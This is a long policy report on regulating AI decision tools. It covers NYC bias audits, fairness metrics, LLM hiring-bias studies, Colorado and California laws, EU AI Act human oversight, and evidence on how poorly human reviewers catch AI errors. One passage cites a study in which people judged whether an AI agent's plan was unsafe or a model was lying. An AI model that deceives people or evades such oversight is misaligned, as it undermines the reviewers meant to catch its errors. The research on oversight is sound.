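Auditors also calculated the ratios in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

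### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

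DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether these broke the law. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. All of them had made some effort to comply, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that ignored the law entirely.

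DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. One likely reason is that applicants can't complain about a missing audit if they don't know the employer uses a tool. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

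Stricter enforcement would address the law's failure to produce many audits, but even if every employer in the city published one, each audit would still measure very little.

### What impact ratios leave out

The audits' largest omission is validity, meaning whether the tool selects people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large group but would be useless for hiring. A tool can also be valid for one job but not another, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

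The required categories also exclude age and disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case against iTutorGroup for $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 would not have required an auditor to look for this.

The ratio also doesn't cover what the employer does with the tool's output. A recruiter who receives a balanced shortlist may still interview only the men on it. With scoring tools, the auditor counts who scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the men's average is 0.2 higher. Then 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, and the audit would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviewed only roughly the top 5%, it would interview 6.1% of men and 4.0% of women, a ratio of 0.66.

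### Why fairness measures conflict

Adding more measures to the audit would help, but no tool could satisfy all of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the skills for the job, perhaps because women have had fewer chances to gain experience. A tool selects 80% of the skilled applicants and 20% of the unskilled ones, with the same error rates for both sexes.

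| | Skilled applicants selected | Unskilled applicants selected | Total selected | Share of those selected who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80% |
| Women | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38 | 63% |

The tool treats equally skilled men and women alike, which many people would call fair, but the women's impact ratio is 0.76, below four-fifths. An employer could also complain that the tool's recommendation is less reliable for women. Lowering the passing score for women would let the employer select more of them, but it would make the error rates differ between men and women. Federal law has also prohibited separate cut-offs by sex or race in employment tests since 1991.

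The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a general version of this conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If the share of people who qualify differs between two groups, an imperfect test can't give both groups equal error rates and equally reliable recommendations. A more accurate test can reduce the conflict, but legislators still have to choose which kind of equality they want. New York City in effect chose one measure by requiring only selection rates, but it didn't set a level that tools must meet.

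The example also assumes that someone knows who is skilled. If an employer judges skill by past performance reviews, and managers unfairly marked women down, a tool could have equal error rates for men and women when measured against those reviews and still be biased.

### Tests of language models

Impact ratios compare different people, so a gap may reflect their qualifications as well as the tool. When the tool is a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by submitting the same CV under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men but scored Black men lower. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points at a given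 cut-off.

An audit could easily miss a bias of that size. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.94, well above four-fifths. But a small disadvantage can add up for someone who applies to hundreds of jobs that use the same model.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences in interview rates, up to 12%, when they added realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed in these.

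Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. But the studies disagree about Black men, which suggests the direction of the bias can depend on the instructions and the setting as well as the model. If so, an audit that pools many employers' data is weak evidence about any one employer's use of the tool.

### The case for audits

Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues credit the law with making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still uses them elsewhere. It is uncertain whether this reduces discrimination, because the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the tools, and no law requires employers to audit the recruiters.

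The published audits also contain figures that regulators would otherwise get only by investigating a complaint. Without these figures, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the low ratios or documented how much data is missing. Many of the faults they found are easy to fix. They recommend that employers file audits in a central public register, that auditors calculate limits for missing data, and that audits use the cut-offs employers actually apply.

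Wright and colleagues suggest going further and setting a minimum ratio. This would give the audit consequences, but it would also penalize employers for chance results in small groups and give vendors a reason to choose the data that produces the best figures. A minimum would work better with a test of statistical significance and a rule on which data to use. Some legal protection for employers that publish a bad result and fix the problem would also weaken the incentive to hide bad results.

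### Colorado and California

Colorado's first attempt to regulate discrimination by AI, SB 24-205 (2024), was more direct than New York City's. It required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. After what Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) describes as sustained political and legal pressure, the legislature replaced the law in May, before it had taken effect.

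The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and several other matters. From January 1, 2027, people must receive notice when an automated tool will influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they must get a plain explanation within 30 days, and can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The act does not require developers or users of these tools to carry out a bias audit. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

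Colorado defined which tools count better than New York City did. A tool falls under Colorado's act if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer can't avoid the act by giving some other criterion slightly more weight. But the legislature kept the notices and dropped the attempt to prevent discrimination directly, much as Idaho's legislature settled for transparency in 2019. Applicants can't learn from an explanation of one rejection that a tool rejects women more often than men, because that takes data on many applicants. Developers must disclose a tool's "known limitations", but a developer that has never tested for bias may not know of any to disclose.

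The details of the rules were still unsettled in late October, when the attorney general's office held a hearing on an interim draft. The office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

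California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer tools. They apply only when a business makes a decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The business must then let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It is exempt from this requirement if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Employers that want this exemption have a reason to test their tools for validity as well as bias.

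## Human oversight in the European rules for high-risk systems

California's exemption for decisions with meaningful human involvement relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, as Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

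### What Article 14 requires

The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable an overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
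- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these requirements cover areas such as data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer therefore has to catch problems that engineers and testers have missed.

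The provider must build oversight controls into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, such as an employer or bank, to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and alert the authorities.

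Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases reviewers handle in an hour and how managers treat those who often disagree with the system.

The act names automation bias, which shows that its drafters knew reviewers can fail. Its rules on suspension and reporting also provide for some failures, so the drafters didn't take oversight entirely for granted. But the act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and its specific remedy for automation bias is for overseers to be aware of it.

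The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches, about 10% if each person wrongly rejects 5%.

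EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Green describes why police use needs checking: officers in London judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

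These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. The amendment also relaxed companies' general duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies previously had to ensure that these staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for competent and trained overseers remains.

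*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts between companies can determine whether a human fallback is real. This is slightly overstated, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that this restriction still applies when an employee merely approves whatever the system recommends.

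### What it takes to catch an error

One researcher said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Four things have to go right for a reviewer to correct an error.

The reviewer must first notice that something is wrong, which is hard even for experts whose job is to look for faults. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which scientists reviewing manuscripts found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and training helped little.

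The reviewer must also be able to judge a case better than the system. A loan officer who sees only the data the system used may have no basis for a better prediction, but one who has spoken to the applicant might know that a drop in income was due to parental leave.

The reviewer needs time to look into the case, but companies may be reluctant to allow it because they often buy these systems to save time.

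Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree with the system. Article 26 requires that reviewers have the authority to do so, but they may hesitate to use it if overriding the system means extra paperwork or blame.

A reviewer must meet all of these conditions to correct an error, so their rates multiply. Suppose a reviewer notices 30% of errors, knows the right answer for 80% of those, has time to act on 80% of those, and feels free to act on 90% of those. The reviewer then corrects only about 17% of all errors, even though three of the four rates are 80% or higher.

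### When review lowers accuracy

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a system's errors and overturns 5% of its correct decisions. The table shows the effect on 1,000 decisions by systems of different accuracy.

| Correct before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 755 |
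| 900 | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 885 |
| 990 | 3 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 943 |

The same reviewer improves the weakest system and makes the other two worse. In general, if the system's accuracy is *a*, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its correct decisions, accuracy after review is

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *oa*.

Human review raises accuracy only if the system's own accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *o*), where *c* is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and *o* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. In this example, the threshold is about 86%. A system that is 99% accurate makes 990 correct decisions in every 1,000, and the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 3 of them to improve its accuracy.

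Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some often do more harm than others. In the second row, review corrects 30 errors and creates 45. That is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each new one. For instance, wrongly cutting off a family's benefits may do far more harm than wrongly paying them for another month.

### The research before 2025

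Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws and bills. Twenty policies restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

Green then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require. People often accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that oversight requirements therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies blame junior staff for a bad system.

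In a later meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results on how well people and AI perform together. The results came from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
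|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

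The 69% is 14 points better than people alone, which is the relevant comparison if society won't accept a fully automated decision, but four points worse than letting the AI decide. The experiments covered many kinds of task and participant, so one can't predict from the averages how a particular bank's reviewers will perform.

### Do reviewers stop discrimination?

Article 14 explicitly aims to protect fundamental rights, so it matters whether reviewers correct a biased system. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 participants in the United States in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

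Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. For high-status jobs, they chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI had a more moderate bias, modelled on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor.

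Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. Their choices followed stereotypes about 13% less, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training helps.

The experiment shows that reviewers can pass on a bias they wouldn't have shown on their own. But following the advice didn't lead participants to choose worse candidates, because the recommended candidates were as good as the others. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught an obvious mistake.

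The Commission's research centre ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Some participants had no AI advice. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well.

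These professionals resisted the advice much more than Wilson's participants. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, so their overrides generally made the decisions worse.

The AI's advice still affected whom the reviewers chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias by nationality. The reviewers' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without AI. Reviewers therefore failed to stop some of the system's discrimination and added some of their own.

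The experiment also comes close to testing Article 14's remedy for automation bias. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

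A company that relies on reviewers therefore still needs to measure results by group, as New York City's bias audits do for hiring tools. It should measure the final decisions as well as the software's output.

### As systems outperform their reviewers

The bird result shows that a reviewer who is better than the system can add a lot, but such reviewers become rarer as systems improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people on tasks such as answering expert questions, reading long texts and detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a group of people was right 49.9% of the time. A program that chose between the two answers according to how confident each was reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

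People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a reviewer of the same ability could correct the AI on at most that share. The model's confidence did little to help identify those questions, because it was often as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues found more room to improve accuracy by combining human and AI judgments. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. They compared the majority answer of three people with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. The model alone was 65.3% accurate. Always taking the people's answer instead would have lowered accuracy to 62.5%,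 while always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have raised it to 78.0%.

Nobody has found a way to make that choice reliably. The researchers tried 260 configurations of automatic selection, and even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. They also deliberately picked tasks on which AI scored below 70%, so people would probably add less on tasks that AI does well.

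People were worse at correcting the AI when they saw its suggestions. Unaided, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also agreed with the AI more often when it was right, so the drop would be easy to miss.

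Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day from a system that is 99% accurate will see an error about every second day, and so has little chance to practise catching them. Green cites older research showing that people's skills can deteriorate once a machine does part of their job.

### The case for keeping a person involved

Human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A person affected by a decision may want someone who can explain it, consider unusual circumstances and take responsibility. Wilson and colleagues list accountability and the ability to challenge a decision's reasoning among the reasons for involving people. Despite the criticism, Green doesn't want governments to rely on machines alone. People also tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy, so the public may still reject a technically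 better system.

Appeals can improve accuracy too, because they direct reviewers to cases where errors are more common. The reviewer in the earlier table lowered a system's accuracy from 90% to 88.5% by checking every decision. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, the same reviewer raises accuracy among those from 70% to 75.5%. People who appeal may also bring new information, which makes errors easier to recognize. But, as Green points out, many people don't know they can appeal or lack the means to do so, and the harm may occur before anyone hears the case.

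Routine review can also work. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts risks to children. The design of the review matters, and the two studies from 2026 measured several options.

| Design | Largest reported gains in people's accuracy | Where it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Show the AI's two likeliest answers with reasons (Xu and colleagues) | From 28.4% to 38.3% on questions where the AI was least confident | No significant gain where the AI was wrong |
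| Split the task and give people the parts the AI is unsure of (Xu and colleagues) | 10 points on factual searches, 18 on expert questions, 25 on long texts | No gain in detecting deception |
| Show three possible answers in random order (Shi and colleagues) | More than 30 points on questions about bias | A loss of 26 points on factual questions |
| Split the task, with the AI's suggested answers filled in (Shi and colleagues) | More than 30 points on questions about bias | Fewer of the AI's errors corrected |

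The gains of 10 to 25 points from splitting tasks come from small samples, with no more than about 30 questions of each kind. Most of the gain from showing two answers came from people adopting correct suggestions. That is useful, but Article 14 requires overseers to recognize when the system is wrong, and neither study found a form of assistance that reliably improved their ability to do so across tasks.

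Shi and colleagues' results suggest a simpler design, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. People who did this corrected over a third of the AI's errors, compared with about a fifth when they saw its suggestions first. A second reviewer could then examine the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In that study, at least 28% of items would have needed a second look. The first reviewer would also have had to judge every item without the AI's help, so a company that bought the system to save labour would lose much of the saving.

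Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, government agencies publish evidence that a form of oversight works and get public approval. A provider or deployer could produce such evidence by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many errors the reviewers correct and how many correct decisions they overturn. Article 14 doesn't require such a trial, but the delayed technical standards could.

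## How misjudging a technique changes what gets regulated

A legislature that overrates human review, or any other technique, may also underestimate how much other measures would help. Suppose an AI product causes 1,000 cases of some harm a year, and a filter prevents 30% of them, leaving 700. A second measure, such as outside testing, would prevent half of the remaining cases, or 350. Legislators who believe that the filter stops 90% expect only 100 cases to remain and the second measure to prevent 50 of them, so they may decide that it isn't worth the cost.

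Overrating a technique could distort priorities in at least five ways. Some are visible in the texts of laws, while others are so far only arguments.

### An easy measure displaces a harder one

Legislatures have dropped demanding measures and kept easier ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes how two states dropped proposals to make developers of frontier models hire outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act originally included this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

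Opposition is enough to explain both changes, so they don't show that anyone overrated the easier measure. Evidence of that would be legislators becoming less willing to pass a harder rule after passing an easier one. California's record suggests the reverse, since its legislature revised the marking law twice in two years and followed its first chatbot law with a stricter one. In 2026 Illinois adopted the compulsory audits that California and New York had dropped. The idea that overconfidence in easier measures displaces harder ones is therefore only an argument, and these cases count somewhat against it.

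### Use of the technique ends the inquiry

A company can also satisfy a law by adopting the visible form of what it requires without achieving its purpose, which researchers call symbolic compliance. Nemecek and colleagues give four reasons to expect this with watermarks:

- Announcing a watermark earns a company goodwill at little cost, since it need not reveal how well the mark works.
- A robust, checkable watermark is expensive and risky. If the company publishes the detector, people can use it to practise removing or forging the mark. If it doesn't, it has to build a secure system to control access.
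- A company that marks its output before its competitors do may lose users to them.
- Political change makes long-term investment unattractive, as when Trump revoked Biden's order.

These are arguments about incentives, and the study doesn't measure how often companies act on those incentives. The pattern has been documented for longer in employment law. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, many American employers set up anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

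Some AI laws do not require companies to act on the problems they find. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that publishes an unfavourable bias audit does not have to act on the result. The advocacy group ARI objects that SB 53 has a similar gap, because a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. The developer can also abandon a safety commitment by publishing an updated policy. Disclosure may still lead to outside scrutiny, since journalists, researchers and other regulators can use what companies publish. How these gaps affect companies' behaviour is therefore mostly a matter of prediction.

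### The public is falsely reassured

Officials make reassuring statements about these techniques. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order on testing under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", as quoted by CSIS. No series of tests can prove a model safe, and the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary program.

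It is much less clear that such statements, or the laws themselves, make people less careful. The nearest evidence is that warnings on some headlines make people trust the unlabeled ones more, but this concerns labels on single items rather than laws. To test the effect of a law, researchers could tell a random half of participants that AI-made pictures must carry a watermark, then show everyone the same unmarked pictures, some of them AI-made. If the informed half mistook more of the AI-made pictures for real ones, knowing about the law would have misled them.

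The public also hears warnings about watermarking. In August 2023, a few weeks after leading AI companies promised to develop watermarks, Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* reported that every expert interviewed considered watermarking insufficient on its own.

### Research and testing go unfunded

ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related enactments by the US Congress from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies run by researchers at Georgetown University. Most of them commission studies, support AI activities, call for evaluations or bring experts together, and very few set performance requirements. One, the IOGAN Act, directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting manipulated media. This record doesn't fit well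 with the idea that Congress treats such techniques as solved, since legislators would have little reason to pay for research on a technique they thought already worked.

Most of these enactments were parts of annual defence bills, so they are little evidence of Congress's view of watermarks or chatbots. Still, Congress keeps commissioning studies, so it doesn't appear to think it has the answers.

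Spending is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, puts American public contracts and grants for AI work of all kinds at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The bodies that measure AI systems started with far less. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for its American counterpart. These early budgets can't show whether testing is underfunded today, and a small budget could have many causes besides overconfidence.

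Researchers have already built some standard tests of watermark robustness, including MarkMyWords for text, WAVES for images and AudioMarkBench for sound. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these remain research tools and argue that regulators should build them into enforceable rules.

### Duties fall on those who cannot meet them

This effect has the firmest evidence, because the duties are written in the bills. Several bills would require a watermark in every output, including answers too short to hold one. California's SB 1000 extended the duty to small developers who modify open models, for which no durable watermark exists. Loose definitions widen the problem. A 3050, one of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected, defines an "AI-generating entity" as any entity that produces AI-generated materials, which could include a bakery that designs a poster with a chatbot. Six of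 the bills they collected didn't define AI.

Some duties also fall on people whom experts consider less responsible for reducing AI's risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But of the 43 documents on marking AI content, 26 place a duty on people who use AI and only 14 on the companies that provide the models. Placing the duty on users can be reasonable, at least for political advertisements.

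The damage from impossible duties is still uncertain. Courts may interpret them narrowly, and prosecutors may leave small developers alone.

### What the counts of laws show

If overconfidence in certain techniques were steering legislators, it might show in the subjects they choose. Counts of new state AI laws for 2025 range from 20 to 159, depending heavily on what they include. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 20 because it covers only bills that could affect how companies develop and use AI. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers much more and counts 144. Stanford HAI counts 150 laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives 159.

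MultiState's breakdown is the most useful here, because it separates laws that impose duties on companies from the rest.

| Type of state law, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on specific uses of AI, above all deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Specific duties for private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Duties for public bodies only | 22 | 15% |
| No duties, such as a law creating a study group | 27 | 19% |

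The largest group mostly restricts what people may create and share. A ban on sexual deepfakes doesn't depend on a watermark or filter working, although some deepfake laws also require disclaimers. Most laws that require companies to use a safety technique would be among the 28, so they are a minority of AI legislation.

Of the bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025, 14.6% concerned government use of AI, 11.7% automated or high-risk decisions, and 10.9% generative AI. General AI safety accounted for 5.4% and frontier models for 2.9%. The subjects then shifted quickly. Brennen reports that by July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, 14 of them on companion chatbots or similar products. Only two states had passed laws on such products in 2025.

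*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks that federal documents address with expert opinion. It covers 684 documents from AGORA, including proposals that never became law, and records which of 24 risks each one addresses. The first five rows of the table are the risks that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated most severe over the next five years. The last two are among the risks that federal documents mention most often.

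| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
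| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| AI systems that lack capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |

The documents don't always focus on the risks that experts consider gravest. Experts put concentration of power among the top five, but only one document covers it in detail. Watermarks, filters and audits would do little about this risk, so the gap is consistent with legislators mainly addressing problems for which someone offers a technique. Hung and colleagues suggest a different reason, that people find it hard to agree on how society should distribute benefits.

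The last row shows that more than a third of the documents mention that AI systems may be incapable or unreliable, which counts against the view that officials take techniques for granted. However, only 71 of those 261 documents describe measures in any detail.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents, after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, has found that such models tend to count risks as covered when a document doesn't really cover them, so the true numbers may be lower. The experts' ratings are also opinions, and could change as AI changes.

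### Why counts cannot reveal a mistaken belief

Two legislatures could each pass ten laws requiring labels and one requiring outside tests for different reasons. Most members of the first might believe that labels stop deception, while members of the second know that labels are weak but can't get enough votes for anything else. The counts would be identical, so they give no reason to prefer either explanation.

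The counts also weight every document equally, although Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, which can make a well-regulated industry look neglected. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but for every broad class of risk, fewer than 30% of the federal documents on it mention finance. Banks already answer to many regulators under laws that don't mention AI.

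Short, vague passages are equally ambiguous. Hung and colleagues think they could be symbolic, acknowledging a risk without doing anything about it, or a deliberate attempt to keep the rules flexible, and that length and detail alone can't settle which. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that most databases measure how much AI governance there is, not whether it achieves its goals.

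Better evidence would come from what legislators do when they learn that a technique is weak. If a bill was based on a mistaken belief, correcting that belief should change the bill. California's SB 1000 doesn't fit that pattern, because it kept its requirement for nearly permanent marks even though its author had acknowledged their weaknesses. Researchers could study this more systematically by briefing randomly chosen legislators on a technique's error rates and comparing their later amendments with those of legislators who weren't briefed.

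### Cheap, visible and politically safe measures

Lawmakers could produce the same pattern without misjudging any technique. Requiring labels on pictures or the publication of a safety plan costs the state little, whereas a testing program needs laboratories and specialists. Voters can also see a label, which may be why many bills specify its size and position but few specify how durable it must be.

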